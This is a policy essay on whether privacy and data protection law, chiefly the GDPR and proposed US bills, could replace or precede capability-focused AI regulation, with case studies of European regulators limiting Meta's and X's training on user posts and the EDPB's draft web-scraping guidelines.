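# Privacy law and the regulation of AI capabilities: can one replace the other?

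## Data rules, capability rules and what is being compared

Governments can regulate artificial intelligence (AI) at several points between the raw data and the finished product. Privacy and data protection laws limit what organisations do with information about people. They apply to AI because developers train models on this information and customers enter more of it when they use them. Some newer laws apply to a model because of what it can do, such as finding flaws in other people's software or explaining how to make a virus more dangerous. Some privacy advocates and scholars hold that strong enough privacy law would deal with most of the harm AI does, so that laws on capabilities are unnecessary or can wait.

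The dispute involves three kinds of rule. Data-focused governance regulates which data about people an organisation may collect, keep, combine and use, for AI or anything else. Capability-focused governance sets rules that apply because of what a model can do, or because of a proxy such as the amount of computation used to train it. Use-focused governance regulates particular applications, such as hiring or credit, regardless of the model or data behind them.

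Suppose a company builds a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, and a chatbot user, a lender and a police force all use it.

### From collected data to a trained model

The developer begins by copying text, code and images, mostly from the web. Much of this is personal data, which the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The European Commission's *Definitions of “personal data” and “processing”* lists an IP address and a phone's advertising identifier alongside names and home addresses, and includes pieces of information that identify someone only when combined. Data in which codes replace names is still covered if the codes can be traced back to a person, but irreversibly anonymised data is not. The GDPR also excludes data about dead people and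 companies.

Processing is an even broader term. It covers any operation on personal data, from collecting and storing to consulting and deleting, and the Commission's examples include shredding documents. A developer that downloads a forum archive to train a model is therefore processing personal data, even if it has no interest in who wrote the posts. Data-focused rules apply from the download, long before there is a model. But they cover only the personal data in the training material, and a chemistry textbook or a manual on network protocols contains almost none beyond its authors' names.

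The next stage is training. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes pre-training as the step in which developers give the model huge amounts of data so that it learns the patterns in them. This step often needs the most computation, and the report projects that it will cost more than $1 billion for some models by 2027. Developers then fine-tune the model, using curated feedback and specialised data to make it better at its intended tasks. Data-focused rules still apply throughout training, because using personal data to adjust a model is also processing. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and lawyers disagree about whether these can themselves be personal data.

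Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is six operations for every parameter and every token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text would need about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A developer can calculate this before training starts, which is a large part of why lawmakers like it as a trigger for regulation. But training compute is only an indirect measure of capability, and a less accurate one than it used to be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes significant gains from techniques that let a system spend more computation on intermediate steps before it answers, and the training total does not include that computation.

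### Testing and release

A capability is something a model can do with the right setup, whether or not its developer intended it. Developers and outside testers use capability evaluations to look for dangerous ones. For example, they might give the model a deliberately vulnerable server and count how often it breaks in. A success proves that the model has the capability, but a failure doesn't rule it out, because the model might have succeeded with a better prompt or better tools.

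The EU's AI Act, a general AI statute that entered into force in August 2024, contains capability-focused rules of this sort. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official list of the Act's definitions, defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed what the most advanced general-purpose models have shown, but it does not define "capability" on its own. The high-impact standard is relative, so a model that met it two years ago may fall well short of it now, even though it is no less able to do harm.

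Capability-focused rules can require tests, require safeguards in proportion to the results, or block release. When they start to apply varies by law. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the opening chapter of the AI Act as amended in July 2026, in which Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act's scope until a model is placed on the market or put into service. The GDPR has no such waiting period, so in Europe the data rules generally apply to developers earlier than the capability rules do, even though capability regulation is usually treated as the more intrusive option.

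A model becomes part of a system when it is released. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents to find out how people use "model" and "system". They found nearly twice as many definitions of systems as of models, and much confusion about where a model ends and a system begins. They propose a serviceable distinction, in which a model is the trained parameters and the architecture (the structure that determines how the parameters combine), and a system is the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. The chatbot website, its filters and its stored conversations belong to the system.

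The boundary between data rules and capability rules has already mattered in practice. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority stopped ChatGPT from operating in Italy, partly because of the personal data used to train its model. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that the restriction applied to the service and did not reach the model, where the data may already have been embedded.

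### Three users

The chatbot user asks about her divorce one day and about a strange program on her laptop the next. What she types about herself is personal data, and the company that runs the chatbot must handle it under data-focused rules. She doesn't have to follow those rules herself, because the GDPR exempts purely personal activity. If she asks for help with an attack on someone else's computer, capability-focused rules are relevant, because they address whether the model is able to help and whether its safeguards would prevent it. A use-focused rule also applies. The European Commission explains that under the AI Act, people should know when they are talking to a machine.

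The lender builds a scoring tool on the same model and feeds it loan applications and bank statements. Under the GDPR, the lender is now a "controller" because it decides why and how to process the data. The scoring is "profiling", which includes automated evaluation of a person's economic situation or reliability. The AI Act adds use-focused duties because it treats credit scoring as a high-risk use. The tool will need a risk assessment, good-quality data, activity logs and human oversight. Lawmakers have postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Mondaq, a publisher of legal commentary. Capability-focused rules hardly matter to the loan applicant, because a lender can refuse someone unfairly with a forty-year-old statistical formula.

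The police force runs the model over camera footage and seized phones. The GDPR does not apply, because Article 2 excludes processing by the authorities that prevent and prosecute crime, and a separate EU directive covers their use of personal data. The AI Act's use-focused rules do apply. They prohibit live facial identification in public places for law enforcement, with exceptions, and class some other police tools as high-risk, such as software that assesses the reliability of evidence. If an intelligence service took over the system solely for national security purposes, neither the AI Act nor EU data protection law would apply, so one could not make up for the absence of the other.

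The lender's case also shows why the word "inference" causes confusion. Engineers use it to mean running a trained model on an input to produce an output. The AI Act uses it in roughly this way when it defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Privacy lawyers use it to mean drawing a conclusion about a person from other facts, as when the lender works out from pharmacy payments that an applicant is ill. A model can translate a recipe without concluding anything about a person, and a clerk can work out that an applicant is ill without using a model. Solove, in *A regulatory roadmap to AI and privacy*, argues that conclusions about people are a special problem for privacy law because they create new personal data that nobody collected, which blurs the line between collecting data and processing it.

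### Laws that mix the kinds

Few statutes contain only one kind of rule. The AI Act is mostly use-focused, with some capability-focused duties for the most advanced general-purpose models, but it also has a data-collection rule that bans the untargeted scraping of face images to build recognition databases. Providers of general-purpose models must also publish a summary of what they trained on. Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, and the GDPR has a use-focused rule in Article 22, which restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. So it is safer to compare rules than statutes. The argument that "the AI Act protects people from unfair credit scores" supports use-focused rules, not capability thresholds.

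### Privacy law in Europe and the United States

The GDPR has applied in the European Union since May 2018. It also binds companies elsewhere if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. An organisation needs one of six legal grounds, such as consent, to process personal data. It must also follow principles including data minimisation (using no more personal data than the purpose requires) and purpose limitation (not reusing data for a purpose incompatible with the original one). People have rights to see their data, correct them, object to their use and, in some circumstances, have them erased. An independent data protection authority in each member state enforces these rules and can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The text may soon change. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating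 stance on Digital Omnibus*, reported in October 2026 that national governments had agreed their position on a package of amendments, wanted to keep the current definition of personal data, and had yet to negotiate with the other EU institutions.

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). Congress has instead legislated for particular sectors, including finance, so a federal privacy statute covers American lenders. *Congress Considers Overhaul of Federal Financial Privacy Law, But There’s a Catch* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes plans to rewrite that statute. Twenty-two states have general privacy laws of their own.

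The main attempt at a national privacy standard in 2026 is the SECURE Data Act, a House Republican bill that had a subcommittee hearing on 3 June. According to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026), it would let people delete and correct their data and opt out of its sale, and would override state laws on the same matters. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, told the subcommittee that the bill would let companies keep collecting whatever they want as long as they disclosed it in a privacy policy. The bill had not become law by early December. *Representative April McClain Delaney Introduces Bill to Strengthen Privacy Protections* (2026) announced a newer bill on 3 December, which concerns the federal government's own handling of personal data. Americans who want privacy law to take the place of AI regulation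 are therefore mostly defending a law that does not exist yet, and the longest record for judging such a law comes from Europe.

### Three positions and how to test them

The replacement claim is that strong privacy law makes capability rules unnecessary. For this to be true, every serious harm that capability rules target must involve personal data at some point where privacy law can act, and the law must work when it acts there. Experiments in which removing personal data from a training set reduced dangerous skills would support the claim, as would cases in which regulators changed what models do and not just companies' privacy notices. One grave harm that involved no personal data would count heavily against it, unless another body of law, such as criminal law or product liability, already dealt with that harm well enough.

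The word "strong" makes the replacement claim hard to test, because defenders can blame any disappointing record on a weak law, and sometimes they will be right. A better statute or a bigger budget might fix enforcement failures, such as a slow or underfunded regulator. More money won't fix failures of scope, where a harm involves no personal data. The GDPR's shortcomings count against the replacement claim only to the extent that they are failures of scope or enforcement problems that any privacy law would face.

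The priority claim is the weaker one, that privacy law should come first because it reduces the most harm soonest. Someone can hold it and still expect capability rules to be needed one day. It is more plausible if most of the harm AI does now involves the use of personal data, regulators can remedy that harm quickly, and severe misuse of capable models is not so close that waiting is dangerous. Part of the disagreement is about values, since people differ over how to weigh many wrongly refused loans against a small chance of a catastrophe. The claim also assumes that legislators have to choose which kind of rule to pass first. The EU already has both kinds, so there the claim can only be about where to put money and staff.

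The remaining view is that both kinds of rule are needed. Its supporters must identify a serious harm that capability rules can reduce and privacy law cannot, and another for which the reverse is true. Solove takes a related view of AI's privacy problems. He thinks new AI laws can help but also wants existing privacy law repaired. Capability rules will not close a gap in privacy law if evaluations miss the dangerous capability, or if developers can stay under the legal threshold without making the model safer. The rules would then add costs without reducing the harm. Rules about specific uses, such as a lending rule that stops unfair refusals or a policing rule that keeps live face recognition off the streets, may also leave less for privacy law or capability rules to do than their supporters suppose.

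## The argument that privacy law can address the main AI harms

The case for dealing with AI through privacy law builds on an older campaign against online tracking. Its supporters seldom set it out step by step, but it has roughly this form:

1. The main harms that AI does depend on personal data.
2. Limits on collecting, keeping and using personal data weaken those harms at their source.
3. Lawmakers have more experience with such limits than with rules on models or speech, and officials would find them harder to abuse.
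4. Privacy law should therefore come first, or it is enough without rules on models.

The last step can conclude with either the priority claim or the replacement claim. Most of the argument's well-known supporters make only the priority claim, and some make a weaker claim.

### EFF's "Privacy First"

The fullest version of this argument is *Privacy First* (2023), a paper by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group. The paper is about the internet in general, and only a small part of it is about AI. EFF argues that many online harms have the same cause: companies record where people go, what they read and whom they talk to, then use or sell the records. Targeted advertising pays for much of this, so banning it would remove most of the reason to collect the data. EFF applies this reasoning to children's mental health, the decline of local news, the prosecution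 of abortion patients, foreign spying and the dominance of a few technology companies.

EFF's model law has eight components. It would ban advertising based on people's online behaviour. It would forbid companies to process a person's data except as strictly necessary to provide what the person asked for, and would require informed, specific, opt-in consent. People could see, correct, delete and move their data. States could pass stricter laws than the federal one. Individuals could sue companies before a judge and win damages. Companies could not charge people more for refusing to give up their privacy, or use deceptive screen designs to obtain consent.

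In the paper's opening summary, EFF writes only "Same answer" about bias in AI systems, but its longer discussion is more careful. There, EFF calls the enforcement of civil rights law in housing, employment and credit a necessary backbone and treats privacy law as support. Privacy law helps at an earlier stage, because a company that never collected data on people's race or sex will find it harder, "though not impossible", to single them out by those traits.

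EFF's claims about generative AI are narrower still. It mentions deepfakes, misinformation and artists' worries about training, and advises legislators not to rush into expanding copyright or criminalising deepfakes. It wants them to fix only one problem immediately: companies training models on their customers' private information. It thinks minimisation and consent rules would help with this. It does not list cyberattacks or weapons among its concerns about generative AI.

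EFF also concedes that privacy law "won't fix everything". Children may still see things they shouldn't, new companies will still struggle against rich incumbents, and governments will still be able to watch people directly. EFF argues for putting privacy law first because it would give people some breathing room while they work out what else to do.

### EFF on models

EFF has since taken positions on models themselves. In a letter on SB 1047, a failed California bill on the most advanced models, EFF (2024) objected to a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. The bill did not make clear how the state attorney general and other agencies could demand a shutdown, and EFF feared that officials would gain control over models with legal uses.

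EFF came closest to arguing that privacy law can replace capability rules in June 2026, when Matthew Guariglia, one of its senior policy analysts, testified before a House cybersecurity subcommittee. *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D* (Guariglia, 2026) calls limits on which models companies may release "neither appropriate nor necessary to address AI risks". But privacy law is only part of the alternative he proposes. To limit surveillance, he wants Congress to stop agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect, and to reform the statute under which the National Security Agency makes companies hand over private communications. To prevent cyberattacks, he wants the government to disclose the software flaws it finds, install updates promptly and move critical systems to programming languages that prevent memory errors, which he blames for at least 65% of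 vulnerabilities. These cyberattack measures are security policy and would make sense even in a country with no privacy law. His testimony therefore supports the view that capability rules are unnecessary, but not that privacy law makes them unnecessary.

EFF's other statements are also hard to reconcile with the replacement claim. It generally favours governing how AI is used, with regulation focused on "who uses AI, what products they use, and how they use them". EFF's *Smart AI Policy Means Examining Its Real Harms and Benefits* (2026) opposes any role for AI in deciding whether to arrest or deport someone, place a child in foster care or refuse disability payments, and rejects the idea that adding a human reviewer would solve the problem. In May 2025 EFF opposed a House proposal to block state AI laws for ten years, arguing that states need to respond to new harms. It later wrote to Congress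 against putting a similar block into a defence bill. Its opposition to these blocks suggests that EFF does not consider AI laws pointless.

Other American civil liberties groups also do not treat privacy law as a substitute for AI law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center helped write the model for a federal chatbot bill that would require disclosures and safeguards, and it welcomed the bill in July (EPIC, 2026). The American Civil Liberties Union criticised a draft federal bill that would largely stop states from regulating AI developers. It listed privacy, anti-discrimination and AI safety laws together as protections that states could lose.

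### Four other versions

Cameron Kerry, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argues for practical reasons that privacy legislation should come first. In *How privacy legislation can help address AI*, Kerry (2023) pointed out that a House committee had approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) by 53 votes to 2 in July 2022, whereas Congress had barely begun work on AI. He admits that someone could accuse him of treating privacy legislation as the solution to every problem in technology, and says it can't solve all the issues AI raises, but he wanted the bill as a starting point.

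Much of what Kerry liked in the ADPPA went beyond limits on data and regulated how data and algorithms are used. The privacy bill would have banned discriminatory uses of personal information. It would also have made companies with at least $250 million in revenue and data on five million people or devices assess their riskier algorithms every year and file the results with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency. Kerry wanted to add a duty to measure what the algorithms actually produce, before and after deployment.

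Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, argues more explicitly that governments should first use and strengthen the laws they have, and only then ask whether AI needs new ones. She made this argument in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record of Amba Kak*, her July 2024 testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, given for herself and her colleague Sarah Myers West. She suspects that starting from scratch suits the large companies, because it takes time and gives them a chance to shape the result. This is the priority claim again, but her privacy law is broad. It would include independent evaluations before a product reaches the public, and companies would have to abandon systems whose design makes harm inevitable. These measures look much like the release limits that Guariglia opposes, although Kak's evaluations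 would look for discrimination, privacy failures and security failures, not for an ability to help with weapons.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy*, Solove makes the narrower claim that a properly designed privacy law would go a long way towards solving AI's *privacy* problems. He takes no position on whether legislators should write new laws or amend old ones. He warns against "AI exceptionalism", by which he means seeing these problems as so new that they need separate treatment. He thinks most of them are old problems of gathering and using data, made worse, and that an AI statute added on top of present privacy law would rest on a flawed foundation. He is closest to the view that both kinds of rule are needed, but he says little about capabilities that don't affect privacy.

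Jennifer King and Caroline Meinhardt, of Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, are less optimistic about existing privacy law. In *Rethinking Privacy in the AI Era* (2024), they argue that even a US law like the GDPR would not be enough on its own to deal with AI's privacy harms, let alone its other harms. They also describe privacy as only one consideration in regulating AI. Their position rules out the claim that privacy law could replace the regulation of AI capabilities, and their proposals fit best with having both.

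### The dispute over consent

These writers all want stronger privacy law, but they disagree about how to strengthen it. American law has mostly relied on "notice and choice", in which a company posts a privacy policy and treats anyone who doesn't opt out as having agreed. Solove cites an estimate that a person would need more than 200 hours a year to read all the policies that apply to them. The GDPR is stricter because it requires consent to be given by a clear affirmative act, but Solove thinks it still leaves too much to the individual.

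AI makes the problem harder. To judge the risk of sharing data with a developer, a person would have to understand the model and examine everyone else's records in the training set, which the developer could not reveal without invading their privacy. A model also learns from patterns across millions of people, so one person's refusal barely changes what it learns. Solove gives the example of American credit reporting law, which lets borrowers correct mistakes in their files but gives them no say in how lenders turn those files into a score. He calls the individual control approach "doomed" and wants the law to control collection and use directly. *Expanding the paradigm* (Zeide, 2025) likewise argues that American privacy law should protect groups as well as individuals and act before harm occurs.

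Kak agrees. She thinks the great advantage of data minimisation is that it binds a company regardless of what its customers have consented to. Her example is an AI health coach, announced that week by OpenAI's Sam Altman and a partner, that would combine people's sleeping, eating and exercise habits with medical data. By her account, the founders answered privacy concerns by saying that people could choose what to share. Kak thinks most people cannot foresee what might happen to such data later, so giving them a choice does little to resolve those concerns.

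King and Meinhardt accept much of this criticism but would repair consent before giving up on it. They want companies to collect data only from people who opt in, and software and intermediaries to carry out each person's preferences automatically. They acknowledge that European rules on cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise visitors, led to consent requests on nearly every site, which annoyed people without telling them much. They hope automation would give people a real choice without asking them to make it hundreds of times.

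A fitness app company might want to train a general-purpose model on its users' sleep records. A law that strengthens consent would let it use the records of everyone who agreed after being asked clearly. Under a law with firm limits, the company would have to show that the training is necessary for the service its users signed up for, even if they agreed to it. EFF's model law has both requirements. Read literally, it would prevent the training even if every user agreed, unless training was part of what they had asked for.

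A real opt-in can reduce collection a great deal if refusing is easy, and EFF points to Apple's opt-in for tracking as an example. But its effect depends on how many people refuse and whether enough others agree for the model to learn the pattern anyway. Firm limits fit much better than an opt-in with the claim that privacy law weakens harms at their source.

The distinction also helps in judging particular bills. The SECURE Data Act relies on individual rights, the approach Solove rejects. The ADPPA came closer to setting firm limits, but experts disagreed about how close. Kerry praised it for requiring companies' use of data to be "necessary and proportionate" to the service or another listed purpose. King and Meinhardt thought it would let companies collect data by default and leave consumers to opt out afterwards. They also thought that neither the ADPPA nor the GDPR provides enough oversight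 of training data.

Firm limits are difficult to enforce. A regulator can easily see whether a company shows behavioural advertising, but has to judge whether it holds more data than it needs. King and Meinhardt note that there is no agreement on how much is too much, except in flagrant cases. General-purpose models make this harder because they have no single purpose against which to measure necessity. Solove quotes Josephine Wolff, William Lehr and Christopher Yoo, who think it nearly impossible to apply purpose limitation or minimisation meaningfully to these models' training data. Solove worries that strict enforcement of some existing laws would deprive AI of the data it needs, while others would hardly restrain it.

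### Objections and replies

The claim that the main harms depend on personal data became harder to defend in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities. An attacker who uses a model to break into a hospital's network may steal patient records, but the software flaw that lets the attacker in is not personal data. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the policy debate after the announcement, most visibly among Trump administration officials who had been dismissing national security concerns about AI.

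Guariglia testified two months after the announcement and accepted that AI had made such flaws far easier to find. He replied that hardening insecure government systems can contain the danger. This may well be true of many systems, but he concedes that some may be impossible to update and that long delays in updating are disastrous. He also offers no comparable answer for biological weapons. These problems do less damage to Kerry and Kak's case for starting with privacy law, because it doesn't require privacy law to cover every harm.

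Limits on data may also fail to weaken harms at the source. King and Meinhardt observe that a company can draw conclusions about a person from other people's data, or from data that is not personal at all. A lender that has never asked about an applicant's ethnicity may still be able to guess it. Minimisation can also make discrimination harder to detect, because auditors need some demographic data to test a system for it. King and Meinhardt think that purpose limitation can allow for such audits.

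To address inferences, the advocates propose regulating how data is used as well as how it is collected. Kak suggests banning particular uses, such as software that claims to read people's emotions, and both she and Kerry want privacy law to prohibit discrimination. This is a good reply, but it changes the argument. A ban on discriminatory lending regulates the lender's decision, which comes long after the data is collected, and it could just as well be part of a lending statute. The more a privacy law relies on such rules, the less evidence its success provides that limits on data work.

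Advocates also say that privacy law is better tested than the alternatives. But governments have much less experience with the firm limits Solove and Kak recommend than with consent and individual rights, which both consider inadequate. Kak acknowledges major gaps in how other countries have implemented their privacy laws, but argues that the United States could learn from this and enforce its own law better. Some American precedent supports her. The FTC penalised Amazon for keeping recordings of children's voices and rejected the company's argument that it needed them to improve Alexa, its voice assistant. The case shows that a regulator can enforce limits on keeping and reusing data against a very large company. However, it involved one product and one kind of recording, which is a much easier target than a model trained on most of the public web.

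EFF has some reason to fear that officials would abuse power over models and speech. Guariglia cites the Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic to make its technology available for all purposes, including mass surveillance of Americans. EFF also objects to laws that would let elected officials decide which online content counts as harmful. But privacy regulators can be heavy-handed too, as the Italian authority was with ChatGPT. EFF's model law would reduce this danger by letting individuals enforce it in court, so that less would depend on a single agency. Solove quotes a broader complaint from Eric Goldman, an American law professor, that as privacy law expands, privacy experts end up making policy on subjects they don't understand. Solove answers that privacy law has always been about gathering and processing personal data. His answer is convincing for scraping and profiling, but it would be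 much less so if a data protection authority had to judge whether a model could help someone make a virus.

One difficulty with putting privacy law first is that Congress has been slow to pass it. When Kerry recommended the ADPPA in 2023, he could argue that it was further along than any AI bill, but it had already failed to reach the House floor in 2022. Grande (2026) reported in *State Privacy & AI Watch* in March 2026 that Congress was still struggling to limit what companies do with personal data. Supporters can fairly reply that AI legislation has also moved slowly. In July 2026, Bullock was still explaining how Congress should fix a proposed federal framework for frontier models. He considered it the best so far but harmful as written because it would override so many state laws.

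But if both kinds of law are slow, the delay is also a reason to work on them at the same time. EFF's hope for breathing room assumed that the remaining problems could wait while legislators dealt with data privacy. That assumption was more plausible in 2023, before Guariglia told Congress how much less skill it now takes to find a way into someone else's computer.

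## Limits on using personal data to train models

The GDPR already applied when companies began training large models on people's posts and web pages. European regulators have since stopped some of this training and set conditions on other training, but training on the public web has continued.

### What a developer must show

A company that trains a model on other people's posts needs one of the GDPR's six legal grounds, and in practice it chooses between consent and legitimate interest. Legitimate interest lets the company train the model without asking for consent if it meets three conditions. The company must have a genuine and lawful interest, such as developing a product. The processing must be necessary for that interest, so the company can't use this ground if a less intrusive method would work as well. Finally, under the balancing test, the rights and interests of the people in the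 data must not outweigh the company's.

The main guidance on applying these conditions to AI is Opinion 28/2024 of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the EU's national regulators agree common positions. The EDPB (2024) reiterated that the GDPR does not rank its legal grounds, so a developer doesn't have to seek consent first. According to IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, the opinion confirms that legitimate interest can generally support developing and using models. *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, a summary by the law firm CMS, stresses that legitimate interest cannot be the default ground. These readings are compatible because the EDPB allows the ground in principle but leaves each company to prove that its own use qualifies. SCL's *EDPB issues opinion on AI models* lists a chatbot that assists users and the use of AI to improve cybersecurity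 among the EDPB's examples of acceptable interests.

A developer with a legal ground for using personal data still has other duties. Under purpose limitation, a social network that collected posts to show them to people's friends must assess whether training is compatible with that purpose. It must consider how closely the two purposes are linked, how sensitive the posts are and how the new use could affect the people who wrote them. Data minimisation, which limits developers to the personal data they need, is hard to apply to language models because they tend to improve with more text, so a developer can nearly always say that it needs more.

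The GDPR is stricter about special category data, which includes information on health, ethnicity, religion and sexuality. It prohibits the use of such data unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. One exception covers information that people have "manifestly made public" about themselves. If a woman writes publicly about her own depression, a developer may be able to rely on this exception, but not if her brother writes about it.

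People can also object, for reasons specific to their situation, to processing that rests on legitimate interest. The company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* points out that this right becomes largely theoretical after training, because there is no obvious way to remove one person's contribution from a model.

### Meta's Facebook and Instagram posts

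In 2024 Meta told Europeans that it would train its language models on public content that adults had shared on Facebook and Instagram, relying on legitimate interest as its legal basis. Meta has its main EU base in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead authority for its data processing across the EU. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes intensive engagement between Meta and the DPC, after which Meta agreed in June 2024 to pause its plan. During the pause, which lasted nearly a year, the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board how the law applied to AI models, and the Board answered in Opinion 28/2024.

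Meta could easily show an interest, since building AI products is a lawful commercial aim. Showing that the posts were necessary was harder, because Meta could have used licensed text, posts by people who had agreed, or synthetic data (artificial text that imitates real text). Meta argued that the posts would help its models understand European languages and local references. Whether this makes the posts necessary depends on how broadly one describes the aim. A model doesn't need every public post in the Netherlands to write decent Dutch, but almost any amount of data can seem necessary if the aim is the best possible model for Dutch users.

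The balancing test depended largely on what users could have expected. CMS notes that the EDPB gives great weight to this and to the steps a company takes to reduce the risks. Someone who posted holiday photos in 2011 may have known that strangers could see them, but could hardly have foreseen language models. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, Meta tried to reduce the risks by giving users clearer notices and a better way to object, removing identifying details from the data and filtering the model's outputs. Meta also said it would honour every objection, which is more than the GDPR requires.

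A German consumer organisation still thought the plan unlawful and asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop it. The court refused on 23 May 2025, days before the training was due to begin. It found that Meta had a legitimate interest, and it saw no less intrusive method that would be equally effective, partly because Meta could not fully anonymise so much material. In the balancing test, it considered that the posts were already public and that users could object or make them private. It also rejected the argument that Meta would breach the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, by combining people's data from two services. These were summary proceedings, in which a court decides quickly on a preliminary view, so the ruling did not settle the law in Germany or the rest of the EU.

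When Meta resumed the training at the end of May, the conditions had improved, but it was still using the same kind of posts for the same purpose without asking people first. The Cross-Border Data Forum gives the regulators too much credit when it says the conditions bore "little resemblance" to Meta's original proposal. An opt-out removes only the posts of people who notice it and fill in the form. Meta's model can learn the same patterns from everyone else's posts, which was Solove's objection to relying on individual choice.

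The case shows that a regulator can delay a very large company for a year and get real safeguards out of it, but it is weaker evidence of where the legal limit lies. Barczentewicz (2026) complains in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that Opinion 28/2024 left much open and gave enforcement authorities broad discretion. Meta passed the test with one set of safeguards, but another developer can't be sure that the same ones would be enough, or that it needs all of them.

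### Training that regulators stopped

The DPC took a harder line with X, Elon Musk's social network. In August 2024 it made an urgent application to the Irish High Court to stop X from using EU users' public posts to train Grok, a chatbot made by his company xAI. The Cross-Border Data Forum says no lead authority had used such powers on AI before. X agreed to stop the processing permanently, and the case ended in September.

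X's undertaking was narrower than the word "permanently" suggests. It covered posts that X had processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024, and did not forbid X to train on public posts in future. The law explains little of the difference between X's case and Meta's. Both companies wanted to use public posts without asking users for permission, and both relied on opt-outs. But Meta had paused before it started training, while X was already training when the DPC went to court.

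By late 2026 the DPC was dealing with a more intrusive source of data: AI agents. These systems carry out tasks for a user and may need access to the user's email and direct messages, which contain information about everyone who has written to that person. EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), relying on reporting by POLITICO, says X had trained models on material about other people gathered through its agent, Grok Bot. The DPC asked X to stop, and in November X confirmed that it had suspended this use.

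On 4 December, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced that several companies, which it did not name, had planned to train models on data extracted from private message services through agents and similar tools, but had now clearly committed not to (*DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools*, 2026). The DPC called such training a serious intrusion into the private space of "users and non-users" and said that it does not comply with the GDPR.

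This is the best evidence in Europe that data rules can prevent a harmful use of data in training. Most of the companies made their commitments before training started, so there was no finished model to argue about. The commitments also protect people who never had a choice. A man who connects an agent to his inbox may have agreed to the developer's terms, but his sister, doctor and colleagues have not. A firm limit protects them in a way that no opt-out for users could.

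The commitments cover only training, so an agent can still read the sister's messages to answer them. The DPC has secured less on special category data, which an agent might find in a health app. Several companies have promised not to train on these data, but discussions continue, and the DPC says companies may use them only in full compliance with the GDPR. For other kinds of personal data, it reminded people of their right to opt out. It has promised further action where necessary. The companies made their promises privately, and so far the public has only the DPC's account of them.

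### Public web pages

A social network can notify its users and give them a form to object to training, but a company that copies the public web usually can't, because it doesn't know who wrote most of the pages or how to reach them. The Irish Data Protection Commission's agreements with Meta and X cover only what people wrote on those companies' own services, not pages copied from elsewhere.

The EDPB addressed such copying, known as web scraping, in July 2026. Its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), still a draft, applies the GDPR to private organisations that scrape the web for training. Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board’s Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026) explains that the EDPB expects consent to be unavailable in most cases and does not treat publishing something as consent to scraping. This leaves developers with legitimate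 interest as a legal basis.

The EDPB does not treat scraping as unlawful in itself. Developing a general-purpose model with no fixed end use can still count as a legitimate interest, according to Revera's *EDPB Opens Public Consultation on Web Scraping Guidelines for Generative AI*, though indiscriminate crawling weakens the claim that the data are necessary. SKW Schwarz reports that in the balancing test the EDPB considers people's control over their data, the chilling effect of feeling watched, and whether a website technically blocks scrapers. A person who wrote on a forum that blocks scrapers would have a stronger case against scraping than one who wrote on an open blog.

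The draft also describes how to minimise data in practice. Before collecting anything, a developer should set precise criteria and exclude sites that clearly oppose scraping, along with types of site that routinely contain certain personal data. Afterwards it can filter out personal details with a recognisable format, such as phone numbers, and replace real data with synthetic data where feasible. It may not have to notify each person if that would be impossible or disproportionately difficult. But Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* says it would then have to publish as complete a list of its sources as possible, ideally searchable by domain name. If developers complied, someone could find out whether a model had been trained on data from a support group she once used. The EDPB also considers it good practice to let people opt out before collection begins.

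Sensitive data are a harder problem, because any large crawl will pick some up. The EDPB relies on *GC and Others*, a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on search engines, which inevitably index pages containing such data. The court held that the prohibition on processing sensitive data applied to a search engine within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities. The EDPB thinks this reasoning can extend to sensitive data that a scraper picks up incidentally, if the developer has taken measures to prevent its collection and spread. A developer that makes a serious effort to do so may therefore be allowed to train on some sensitive data, even though the GDPR in principle prohibits processing it. The EDPB has chosen not to read the law as a strict ban, which would probably end general web scraping.

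Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) praises the EDPB for admitting that a developer may not know everything it has collected and can't easily make a model unlearn it, but criticizes the EDPB for not always adjusting its requirements to match. If training is hard to reverse, the limits imposed before it begins matter more, which is a good reason to make them stricter, although developers could use the same criticism to argue for looser rules.

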